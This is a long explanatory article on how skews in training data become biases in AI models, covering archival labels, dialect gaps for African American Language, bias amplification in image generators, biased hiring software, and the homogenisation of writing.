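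The catalogue names a person in 22.0% of records described as European but only 3.5% of those described as African. Most of the named Africans were rulers, and some entries in the name field are only descriptions, such as "2 plantation workers". One photograph has the tags "man", "spear", "weapons" and "population". A model trained on such tags can learn to recognise spears, but it can't recover names that were never recorded.

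Old terms can also enter language models. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) documents a project that turned historical newspapers into billions of tokens of training text. It warns that the catalogue information may contain racist language, because librarians often reuse the original creators' descriptions and because national standard terms can be outdated. This warning affects a model only if developers include it in the training examples or use it to choose them.

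Replacing the terms is difficult. The professionals who took part in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025) discussed a request that the University of Edinburgh's archive adopt the term "Gypsy Roma Traveler" in a description. One wondered who had the right to decide. Another wanted to keep some older terms because they were evidence of transgender history. Time is also short, and one participant said that archives would always need "an army of catalogers".

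In *From Bias Paralysis to Bias as a Category of Analysis*, Luthra and Zijlma argue that historians need the original wording as evidence, but that models should not amplify it. They point out that descendants of enslaved people sometimes have to search for their ancestors in lists of "commodities". Deleting that word would hide how the people who wrote the record saw those they enslaved, while leaving it unexplained repeats the insult. A common compromise is to keep the old term and add an explanation and alternatives beside it. Gavali and colleagues caution that this improves single terms but not the structure of a vocabulary. For example, a note won't separate distinct ideas that a catalogue groups under one term.

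Methods designed for modern photographs may not help either. Gavali and colleagues report that DebiasCLIP, a version of CLIP altered to reduce bias, found women in colonial photographs less accurately than the unaltered model did. Its search for a White person returned no White people.

### Can anyone measure discrimination without categories?

Even if categories distort people's identities, leaving them out of the data can make bias harder to detect. Researchers could show that a hospital algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs only because the records included race. Khan and Fu, who strongly criticise racial labels, accept that measuring fairness in practice requires some reference to real groups. People also suffer discrimination because of the race others believe them to be, even when that belief is wrong.

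The United States faced this dilemma in the 1990s, when multiracial Americans campaigned for a way to record more than one race in the census. Many civil rights groups objected that the change would weaken the statistics they needed to prove discrimination. In 1997, the government decided to let people tick several boxes but didn't add a "multiracial" box. This keeps more information, but someone still has to decide how to count people who tick more than one box. If 12 of a company's 100 employees tick only "Black" and another 6 tick both "Black" and "White", its workforce is 12% or 18% Black, depending on whether those 6 are included, and a report can give both figures.

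Another compromise is to match the label to the harm. Perceived race works better for measuring how strangers or employers treat someone, a person's own description for questions of identity and culture, and skin tone for testing a camera. Girrbach and colleagues also limit how others may use their labels by releasing them only on request. They use the labels to describe the whole collection, not to draw conclusions about individuals.

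Finer categories reveal differences that broad ones hide, but they leave fewer people in each group. If a system fails for 5% of 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. With 50 people, it is about 6 points, so a real gap between groups is easy to miss. Bowker and Star recommend flexible classifications that preserve traces of how people built them. For a training dataset, this could mean storing every annotator's answers and instructions, so that later researchers can regroup the examples without relabelling them all.

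## How does a skew in the data become a behaviour of the model?

A skewed collection can shape a model in two ways. If most captions that mention nurses come with pictures of women, the model learns to associate nurses with women. If a collection contains little text in a dialect, the model learns that dialect poorly.

Both effects follow from the way training lowers the average loss. Suppose the words "the engineer said that" continue with "he" in 75% of the training texts and with "she" in 25%. If a model gives "he" the probability p and "she" the rest, its average loss on the next word is

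average loss = −0.75 × ln(p) − 0.25 × ln(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest when p is 0.75, so training pushes the model to reproduce the proportions in the data. But AAL is so rare in the data that predicting it well barely lowers the average loss.

### From pairings to associations

Girrbach and colleagues measured the first effect in LAION-400M, using their labels for the people in its pictures. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that appeared in at least 100 captions. For each word, they selected the captions whose pictures showed only men or only women and calculated the women's share. They then measured the bias of two kinds of model:

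- For CLIP, they compared how closely each word matched pictures of women and pictures of men.
- For Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, they requested pictures of a sailor, a homeowner and so on, and calculated the share that showed women.

Next, they fitted a straight line to predict each model's bias from the bias in the data. The line explained 57% to 71% of the variation in one CLIP model's bias, depending on the test pictures, and 63% to 64% for two versions of Stable Diffusion. They summarise the result as 60–70%.

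That percentage measures how well the data predict differences between words. It doesn't mean that the data caused 64% of any particular word's bias, and it doesn't show whether the model made the skew worse. If a model exactly doubled every word's skew towards men or women, a straight line would still explain 100% of the variation.

The data are nevertheless a likely cause, because the CLIP models learned from this collection. But nobody retrained the models with different pairings to see whether the bias changed too. Stable Diffusion learned from other, larger LAION collections, and the counts from LAION-400M predicted its bias about as well as CLIP's. The counts may therefore partly reflect patterns found across the web. Girrbach and colleagues suggest experiments with rebalanced data for race. Their own test for race failed because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-White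 people.

The other 30–40% of the variation could come from measurement error, the training process or indirect links in the data. If "welder" often appears with "helmet", and "helmet" with men, a model could connect welders with men even if the data contained few pictures of male welders. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation.

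### Do models exaggerate the skew?

A model amplifies bias if its output is more skewed than its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. They measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the generated pictures and subtracted the same distance for the training pictures. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those the model generated, so the amplification was

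|10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points

The average over all occupations was 12.57 points. But the captions in the training data differed from the prompts, which were short requests such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions contained a gender word for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Among engineers whose captions, like the prompt, had no gender word, just 10% were women, and the model reproduced that share in its pictures.

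The average amplification shrank as the researchers made the captions and prompts more alike:

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts and without gender words | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

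The last figure understates the model's amplification, because more than half of the captions stated the person's gender and the model only had to follow them. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. It also varied with the wording of the prompt. With the closest match between captions and prompts, 1.11 points remained for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Mismatches between captions and prompts therefore explain much, but not all, of the amplification.

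Whatever the explanation, Stable Diffusion produces a woman only 10% of the time when asked for an engineer. But the explanation affects the remedy, since developers could rewrite training captions to resemble people's requests. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a 2026 survey, cites the engineer figures as its example of amplification, although Seshadri and colleagues chose them to show how a simple comparison can mislead.

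*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues more broadly that studies typically find stronger biases in language models than in their training data or in the people who wrote it, and that models also develop new biases, such as a preference for AI-written text. However, comparing a model with people or official statistics doesn't show whether it is more biased than its training data. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that a model can be more skewed than the real workforce simply because its data were. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial language models because the companies don't publish the data.

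Real amplification occurs under some conditions. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research into how models change during training, cites evidence that it happens mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the thing the model has to identify. If a picture clearly shows a woman but only hints that she is an engineer, the model may use her gender to guess her job. The paper adds that nobody has yet traced a numerical imbalance all the way from data to finished model. Developers who want 25% of generated engineers to be women can't achieve that just by making 25% of the training examples women.

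### What happens to language that is rare in the data?

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared how models process AAL and SAE at each stage, using pairs of texts with the same meaning. Some pairs consisted of an AAL tweet and a person's rewrite of it in SAE, and others of a reasoning problem in both varieties. A separate model that compares meanings gave the tweets and their rewrites an average similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical. Unrelated texts scored 0.41.

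**Tokens.** Before a model reads a text, software called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Common words often get a token of their own, so "building" can be one token while "buildin'" becomes three. The AAL tweets needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than the SAE versions, or about one extra token in a 15-word message. They needed more with all seven tokenisers, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's. But computer-generated sentences in Indian and Singaporean English typically needed fewer tokens than SAE.

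If the models struggle with African American Language (AAL) because the tokeniser splits unfamiliar words into odd pieces, they should do better when they read the problems one character at a time. Yang tested this on nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The accuracy gap between AAL and Standard American English grew in five models and shrank in four, with no significant overall change. The way the tokeniser splits a prompt therefore can't be the whole explanation. But these models were trained on ordinary tokens, so the test can't rule out that the tokeniser caused the difficulties during training.

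A training gradient is the list of small changes that one example would make to a model's adjustable numbers. Yang compared gradients using a measure that equals 1 when two examples push the model in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Two different SAE problems scored 0.57 on average, but an SAE problem and its AAL version scored only 0.35. Deleting 15% of the characters in an SAE problem had about the same effect, with a score of 0.36.

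Yang concludes that AAL is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text. The gradients alone don't establish this, because an AAL text might produce a gradient in a different direction simply because its spelling and grammar differ. The loss is clearer evidence that the models have learned AAL less well. It averaged 0.56 higher per token on AAL, so the models typically gave an AAL token about 57% of the probability they gave an SAE token. These models had not yet gone through post-training, so the gap arose before that stage.

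In post-training, developers often use a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to score another model's answers. Mire, Aysola and colleagues had already studied bias against AAL in reward models in *Rejected Dialects*, and warned that subjective ratings and unrepresentative raters can introduce new biases. Yang's results for ten reward models were less consistent. The models slightly favoured SAE on programming problems and AAL on logic and planning problems. When they scored single tokens without context, they generally gave higher scores to those found only in the dialects. Reward models this inconsistent can't be relied on to correct a gap left by pretraining.

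Finally, Yang tested reasoning accuracy by giving eight models about 1,200 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and planning. The table shows the percentage the models solved when they could reason step by step.

| Model family | Larger model, SAE | Larger model, AAL | Smaller model, SAE | Smaller model, AAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 91.1% | 88.0% | 90.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 92.3% | 87.9% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
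| Llama 3 (Meta) | 73.7% | 69.3% | 55.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 66.7% | 65.1% | 63.9% | 59.7% |

Every model did worse in AAL, whether or not it could reason before answering. For the larger GPT-5.5 model, the drop of three percentage points meant about a third more wrong answers. The gap did not appear in every type of problem. The smaller Qwen model, for example, scored almost six percentage points higher on planning problems in AAL than in SAE. The gaps may differ in newer models.

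Unfamiliar spelling alone probably doesn't explain the lower accuracy. In a separate test of smaller models, AAL reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, whereas random typing errors, odd capitals and translation into other languages reduced it by at most 1.2. AAL's scarcity in training corpora is a plausible cause. But Yang trained no models, so the study shows where the gaps appear but not what caused them. A direct test would be to add AAL to a corpus, train a new model on it and measure the gap again.

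### Judging people by how they write

A model can understand a dialect and still produce prejudiced judgements of its speakers. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024) describes how Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested this with the matched guise technique. In the original method, listeners hear one speaker read the same text in two languages, then describe the speaker's character. Hofmann's team gave language models a text in AAL or SAE, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "He tends to be", and compared how likely the models were to complete it with various adjectives.

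The models linked AAL with "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty", stereotypes that American students expressed in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When a prompt mentioned a Black person directly, the models tended to produce compliments such as "intelligent" and "ambitious". In further tests, they assigned AAL speakers less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of a crime. They more often chose the death penalty over a life sentence for AAL speakers who had committed murder. Larger models showed less open racism but more covert racism, and training on human feedback did not remove the covert racism.

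Those models, which included GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. Two tests from 2026 looked at newer models or other kinds of comparison. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models judged AAL tweets more harshly when shown an SAE tweet alongside than when scoring each tweet separately. This matters for tasks such as ranking job applicants. Telling the models the dialect generally did not reduce the bias, and for some models it increased it. Models had answered politely in the 2024 test, but Hofmann and colleagues had named a race, whereas the new test named a way of speaking.

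Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada tried to separate prejudice about race from prejudice about prestige. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the usual comparison of AAL and SAE. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, with the same meaning within each group, and asked ten openly available models to judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Orji argues that any difference in the judgements must come from the dialect, because the meaning stays the same.

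That reasoning identifies what in the prompt changed the answer, but tests of outputs alone can't show where the model learned to react to it. A model might associate AAL with insults because the two appear together in its corpus, because it has seen too little ordinary AAL, or because the people who rated its answers disliked the dialect. Hofmann suspects the cause lies with the people who train, test and evaluate models, but his experiment did not compare these explanations.

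Even inspecting the training texts might not reveal the cause of a model's bias. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can acquire a bias against a group from AI-generated text that never mentions the group.

### Accents and hiring games

Models that take speech as input can respond to a speaker's accent as well as their words. *VIBE* (2026) found that accent changed the answers most when the models gave advice and least when they reviewed job candidates. One of its two collections of recordings had only 24 speakers, but the models' bias rankings were similar on both. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports smaller effects. In one model, advice to speakers with a Southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than advice to speakers with an Eastern European accent. The models were about equally polite to everyone, so a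 user would probably not notice the difference. When an AI judge chose the best and worst answers in each group, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream American English.

These experiments used artificial tasks, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million real applications, made from 2018 to 2022 to 156 employers that used software from a company called pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like the employees.

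The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for White applicants, and US guidelines call for scrutiny when that ratio is below 80%. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and the ratio was below 80% by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. These included some popular jobs, which received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The equivalent share for Asian applicants was about 15%.

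The games did not ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. A skew could still survive through the choice of training examples. If an employer had hired few Black people, the model would learn to favour applicants who played the games like the employer's mostly non-Black staff. The study did not test this explanation, however, and about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. Using one supplier also spreads any error across employers, since 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, more than would be expected by chance.

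### Are design choices to blame?

Some researchers object that this focus on data excuses developers too easily, because developers' technical choices can also create or enlarge a gap. This is clearest when the bias changes while the data stay the same.

One such choice, made after training, is a setting called temperature. A chatbot usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and temperature adjusts those probabilities first. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The 75% for "he" and 25% for "she" in the earlier example then become 90% and 10%, although the model has not changed.

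Roos and colleagues found a similar effect in image generators, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. At each step, the program can estimate the picture with and without the user's request and exaggerate the difference. The strength of this exaggeration is called guidance. In a model trained on faces that linked youth with women and age with men, strong guidance made the pictures more skewed than the data, while weak guidance with few steps made them less skewed.

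The number of steps also affected the skew. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a portrait of a lawyer, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps, so the share of women was nearly four times as high at one setting as at another. Picture quality stopped improving while the skew was still growing, so developers could reduce the skew somewhat with little loss of quality. But even the best setting produced about 95% men, so changing the settings reduced the bias the model had already learned without removing it.

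The tokeniser is the main suspected cause of performance gaps between languages. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) argues that many of these gaps come from modelling choices that suit some languages badly, rather than from any inherent difficulty of the languages. It recommends tokenisers that preserve meaningful parts of words, but also better selection of text, so it still treats the data as part of the problem.

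*The Script Tax* (2026) compared two ways of writing the same content and found that one needed about 3.4 times as many tokens and ran 16.5 times more slowly. A skew in the data can enter a model's design through the tokeniser, which itself learns from text, usually by merging letters that often appear together. It therefore tends to split a form of writing that is rare in that text into small pieces.

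*The Token Tax* (2025) found that ten models were on average 30 percentage points less accurate in African languages than in English. Accuracy was lower in languages that needed more tokens per word, across all ten models and all five school subjects tested. The paper acknowledges that languages with little training text also tend to need more tokens, so the lack of text may explain part of the pattern.

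*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (October 2026) reports on 123 models trained with 54 different tokenisers. The main comparison kept the training text, model design and amount of training the same, so differences in performance came from the tokeniser. The choice of tokeniser mattered most for languages with little training text. Yet giving those languages a larger share of the text used to build the tokeniser made the models worse at predicting text in them.

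## Do models trained on such data make writing and images more uniform?

Homogenisation is a measurable loss of variety. A model could cause it without producing anything insulting, if people who would have written differently all accept the same suggestions. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that language models do cause it. In their account, the models learn mainly from dominant groups' writing. Filters that favour standard language make this writing more uniform, and the models then favour common wording over rare wording. Many people use the same few models, pick up their style and publish text that later models learn from. The article appeared in a journal in March 2026. Julia Grimmett of the University of Southern California describes it as an opinion paper, so each part of the argument needs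 its own evidence.

Training pushes a model to match the proportions in its data, so prediction alone doesn't make it favour common wording. Variety falls when developers lower the temperature, and also during post-training. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reports that earlier researchers most consistently identify post-training as the main cause of uniform output. The paper adds that post-training should make answers more accurate and less toxic, so some narrowing is desirable.

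Even a model that exactly reproduced the proportions in its training data could make people harder to tell apart. Suppose half of a company's staff always open emails with "Dear" and the other half with "Hi". If they all let a model choose, and it picks each greeting half the time, the company's emails stay as varied as before, but the greeting no longer helps identify the writer.

### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

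Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English, three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed.

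The researchers used software to turn each of the 472 texts into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its content and style. They compared embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. They also trained a classifier to predict from the embedding whether an Indian or an American had written the text.

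| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of an Indian and an American text on the same topic | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier's accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier's accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with AI, so those emails had almost no cues left for the classifier to use. The emails didn't mention national dishes or festivals, so the AI's suggestions seem to have changed the style as well as the subject matter.

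Texts also became more alike within each country. Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unaided ones. The suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small. The Indian shift may be larger partly because the Indians accepted more help, with AI supplying about 53% of their text and 42% of the Americans'.

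Correcting Indian writers' grammar doesn't explain the result, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups. With the suggestions, the vocabulary of the Indian texts became slightly richer, matching that of the American ones, but the texts lost detail. One participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while a text written with AI focused on family gatherings, gifts and warmth.

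The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Sushi appeared in three texts that Indians wrote with AI and in none that they wrote without it. But the share of Indians who chose Christmas hardly changed, from 3 of 24 to 5 of 36. The evidence for a change in preferences is therefore much weaker than that for a change in style. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

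### Polishing a finished text

Many people write a draft and then ask a model to improve it. In *The Cost of Perfect English* (Liu and Zhu, 2026), four models polished 106 argumentative essays on part-time jobs or a smoking ban, written by university students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Liu and Zhu counted the words and questions that address the reader, and hedges such as "perhaps" that soften a claim.

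| Average per 1,000 words | Students | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen-2.5-Max | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We", "you", "our" and similar words | 17.16 | 1.92 | 2.72 | 3.77 | 4.55 |
| Rhetorical questions | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Hedges | 7.97 | 7.88 | 8.68 | 6.50 | 3.98 |

All four models removed most of the words that address the reader, but they differed in how they handled hedges. One student's sentence "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant" became an impersonal statement about health hazards.

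The prompt largely required this, because it instructed the models to meet the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse". The study had no neutral prompt for comparison, so it can't show what the models would do by default. Its evidence that the students' writing became more alike is also weaker than it looks. The standard deviation for words like "we" fell from 22.86 to between 3.16 and 8.10, but words that hardly appear can't vary much. Relative to the average, the spread rose for three of the models and fell only for Gemini.

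Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) did use neutral prompts in a larger experiment, reported in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*. They had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research texts from before ChatGPT's release, and scored each text's complexity before and after. The variance of the scores, which measures how much the texts differ in complexity, fell by 21% to 50% across datasets and models. The meaning mostly survived, with 87% of the texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to their originals.

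### Image generators that rewrite the request

Commercial image generators often have a language model add details to a request before the image model receives it. Users usually can't switch this off. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room", and submitted each one once without a place and once for each of 31 combinations of language and place, making 8,960 requests in all.

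They first measured how much naming a place changed the rewritten request. The change was smallest for the United States in all three systems, followed by the United Kingdom. This suggests that the systems' default living room is close to an American one. But the requests without a place were in English too, so part of the pattern may come from the language.

A second score measured flattening, meaning that the system adds the same few words whatever the topic. It averages two shares:

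- the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place;
- the share of requests to which the system adds at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. Their ten most distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77–96% of the rewritten requests. Requests about Finland included snow and pine trees even when the topic was politics or advertising. Those about Egypt included pyramids and those about Mexico included sombreros, but the high scores for Switzerland and Finland show that flattening doesn't simply depend on whether a country is Western.

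Urman and colleagues tested whether the added words change the pictures by giving original and rewritten requests to two open image models that have no rewriting step. Only the rewritten requests made kangaroos distinctive of Australian pictures and pubs distinctive of British ones. For India, the models produced bindis and curry even from the original requests, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The main test covered four English-speaking contexts and one company's rewriting system, though a smaller test on Switzerland gave similar results.

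Rebalancing an image collection can't remove stereotypes that enter when a separate system rewrites the request. But that system is a trained language model, so the stereotypes may still come from its training data. Urman and colleagues suspect that shared data and training procedures are the cause, because the same stereotypes recurred in all three systems.

### What happens when models learn from model output?

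Text written with AI ends up on the web, where developers collect training data. Suppose a model learns the exact proportions in 1,000 human texts and then writes 1,000 new ones, which become the only training data for the next model. If an expression occurs in one of the human texts, each new text has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing it. The chance that none of them does is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the expression is missing from all 1,000 texts, no later model can learn it. The table shows the approximate chance that an expression has disappeared after several rounds.

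| Human texts containing the expression | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 in 1,000 | Below 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 in 1,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Rare expressions disappear first because a small random drop in their frequency is enough to eliminate them. These losses accumulate because each round discards the old texts, whereas the urn in the policing example kept its old balls, so its proportions gradually settled.

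A low temperature speeds this up and can eliminate common expressions too. At a temperature of 0.5, an expression with a 10% probability, whose only alternative has 90%, falls to 1.2% in the first round and about 0.015% in the second.

Human text can bring a lost expression back. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 texts in each round come from people who still use the one-in-a-thousand expression at its old rate. The expression then has about a 10% chance of returning in any given round. Keeping the original human texts in every training set would stop the expression from disappearing completely. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that AI systems increasingly produce the web's content and exchange it with one another. A new crawl may therefore contain less independent human writing than its size suggests.

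People also have preferences of their own, which can keep their writing distinct. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse this mathematically. In their model, a writer's long-run style is

(1 − λ) × own preference + λ × the model's style

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the pressure to conform. Imagine that one writer prefers a phrase 80% of the time and another 20%, that λ is 0.5 and that a shared model uses the phrase 90% of the time. The writers settle at 85% and 55%, which halves the gap between them from 60 points to 30. If the model also learns equally from both writers, its own rate moves to 50% and theirs to 65% and 35%. The gap is still 30 points. Learning from users moves the shared style but doesn't by itself bring the writers closer together.

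This doesn't contradict the first calculation, because Thejaswi and colleagues track exact proportions and leave out the random loss of rare expressions. They also find that writers may conform more than is good for everyone, since each gains from sounding fluent while others lose the benefit of that writer's distinctive voice. Their results come from mathematics and simulations, so they show what could happen but don't measure how fast it is happening.

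### A similarity measure that responds to length

If AI is making writing more uniform, online discussions should have become more alike since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Fengming Liu earlier reported such a change among conservatives on Reddit but not among liberals. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examines the 6.06 million comments behind that result and concludes that it came mostly from the comments' length.

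The original study used embeddings from DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences. On this measure, even random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.924. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 long comments to different lengths. Average similarity was 0.904 when they kept ten words and 0.968 when they kept 150. That difference is eight times the reported change among conservatives, although the writers and topics were the same.

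Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Their measured similarity fell and levelled off at the same times. The original analysis compared later similarity with a continued fall, so it counted the levelling off as a rise.

As a placebo test, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length from any group and month. This removed any real convergence and kept only the lengths. The difference between conservatives and liberals was still 0.0072, 81% of the 0.0089 in the real data. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer significant with DeBERTa or with two models trained to compare sentences.

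The same error appeared on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Answers on two large technical sites seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, but they had also grown longer, and the placebo reproduced the whole effect. Choosing a better embedding model doesn't always fix the problem. In the Reddit test, similarity scores from one of the two models trained for the purpose still rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the comments got longer.

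### Which findings survive better measurement?

This criticism does little to weaken the controlled experiments. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that measure variety with embeddings. They judged 6 of the 12 that compare different periods to be at risk of such errors, but only 4 of the other 19. Agarwal and colleagues randomly assigned writers to work with or without AI, and the texts in all four groups were similar in length. The drop in the classifier's accuracy is further evidence that doesn't rely on average similarity.

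Liu and Shu also retested an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some short-story writers received an idea from AI. Those writers' stories were more alike than the others under all three embedding models. The AI-assisted stories were also 10–17% longer. After a correction for length, most of the increase in similarity remained, but it was no longer quite statistically significant.

A common correction reversed this result. It subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescales the remainder to a standard length. If two similar stories are left with (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), rescaling turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are ten times as far apart. The AI-assisted stories lay closest to the average, so the correction made them look more varied than the unaided ones.

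The evidence from real platforms is weaker. Sourati and colleagues tracked Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts from 2018 and found that the variance in complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. They didn't measure this with embedding similarity, so the Reddit artefact doesn't apply directly. But the decline in the abstracts began before ChatGPT, and the estimated amount of AI text in local news didn't predict later changes in variance. It did on Reddit, but that test used the previous 20 months as predictors with only 83 months of data. Other forces can also make people's writing more alike. In Liu and Shu's corrected data, conservatives and liberals moved closer together between 2019 and 2022, but this had stopped by ChatGPT's release.

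Ideas may not converge even where wording does. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where everyone in a contest works on the same data problem. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number, called a seed, and programmers have long liked to use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and, by the study's regression, about 1.2 points a month afterwards. The share reached 91.9% in May 2026.

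To separate wording from approach, Burtch hid the seeds and compared the programs first by the frequencies of words and symbols in the code, then by embeddings from a model trained to find code that does similar things. For each contest, Burtch calculated the average distance between programs and the "effective rank", roughly the number of independent ways they differed.

| Change in monthly trend after ChatGPT | Wording of the code | Approach |
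|---|---|---|
| Average distance between programs | −0.0017 | −0.0007 (not significant) |
| Effective rank | −0.160 | +0.044 (not significant) |

The distance result for approach is inconclusive because its margin of error includes a fall as large as the one in wording. Burtch's distance measure also uses the correction that reversed the effect in the short stories. The effective rank does not use that correction, and its margin of error excludes a fall like the one in wording, so it is the better evidence that approaches stayed varied. Contests with more AI-written code still had somewhat more similar approaches by the distance measure, which hints at convergence, though the link was about half as strong as for wording.

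The code converged most in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts. The choice of machine-learning algorithm wasn't affected. Burtch suggests that programmers still choose the method themselves and leave the details to the AI. This would also fit the Indian writers who chose to write about Diwali and let the model supply the adjectives. But Kaggle rewards people for finding a better method than their rivals. Someone who asks an AI to fix a bug at work and doesn't mind how it does so also leaves the method to the model, so approaches may converge more in routine work than in contests.

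## How can one measure the skew of a collection?

The supposed convergence of Reddit comments came mostly from a measure that responded to length. Audits of training data run a similar risk, because nobody can inspect billions of pictures or pages by hand, and the software that does it makes mistakes of its own. A careful audit has six steps:

1. Choose a population to compare the collection with.
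2. Draw a random sample from the collection.
3. Label the people or texts in the sample.
4. Correct the totals for labelling errors.
5. Test whether some groups appear with particular traits unusually often.
6. Have people check some of the labels by hand.

In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) audited the collection that combines the English LAION-2B with a multilingual part of similar size. They did not correct their totals or check labels by hand, and their figures show why both steps matter.

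### Compared with whom?

White people made up 50–60% of the faces in the audit. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared this with a baseline of 16%, roughly the share each of their six racial groups would have if all were equally common. This baseline depends on the categories. The researchers had merged East Asian and Southeast Asian people into one group, and separating them would have lowered the baseline to 14%. If they had instead compared the faces with the population of a country where 55% of residents are White, they would have found little or no skew.

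The right comparison depends on how the collection will be used. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline treats balance as desirable and that no single mix suits every purpose.

### What does the margin of error leave out?

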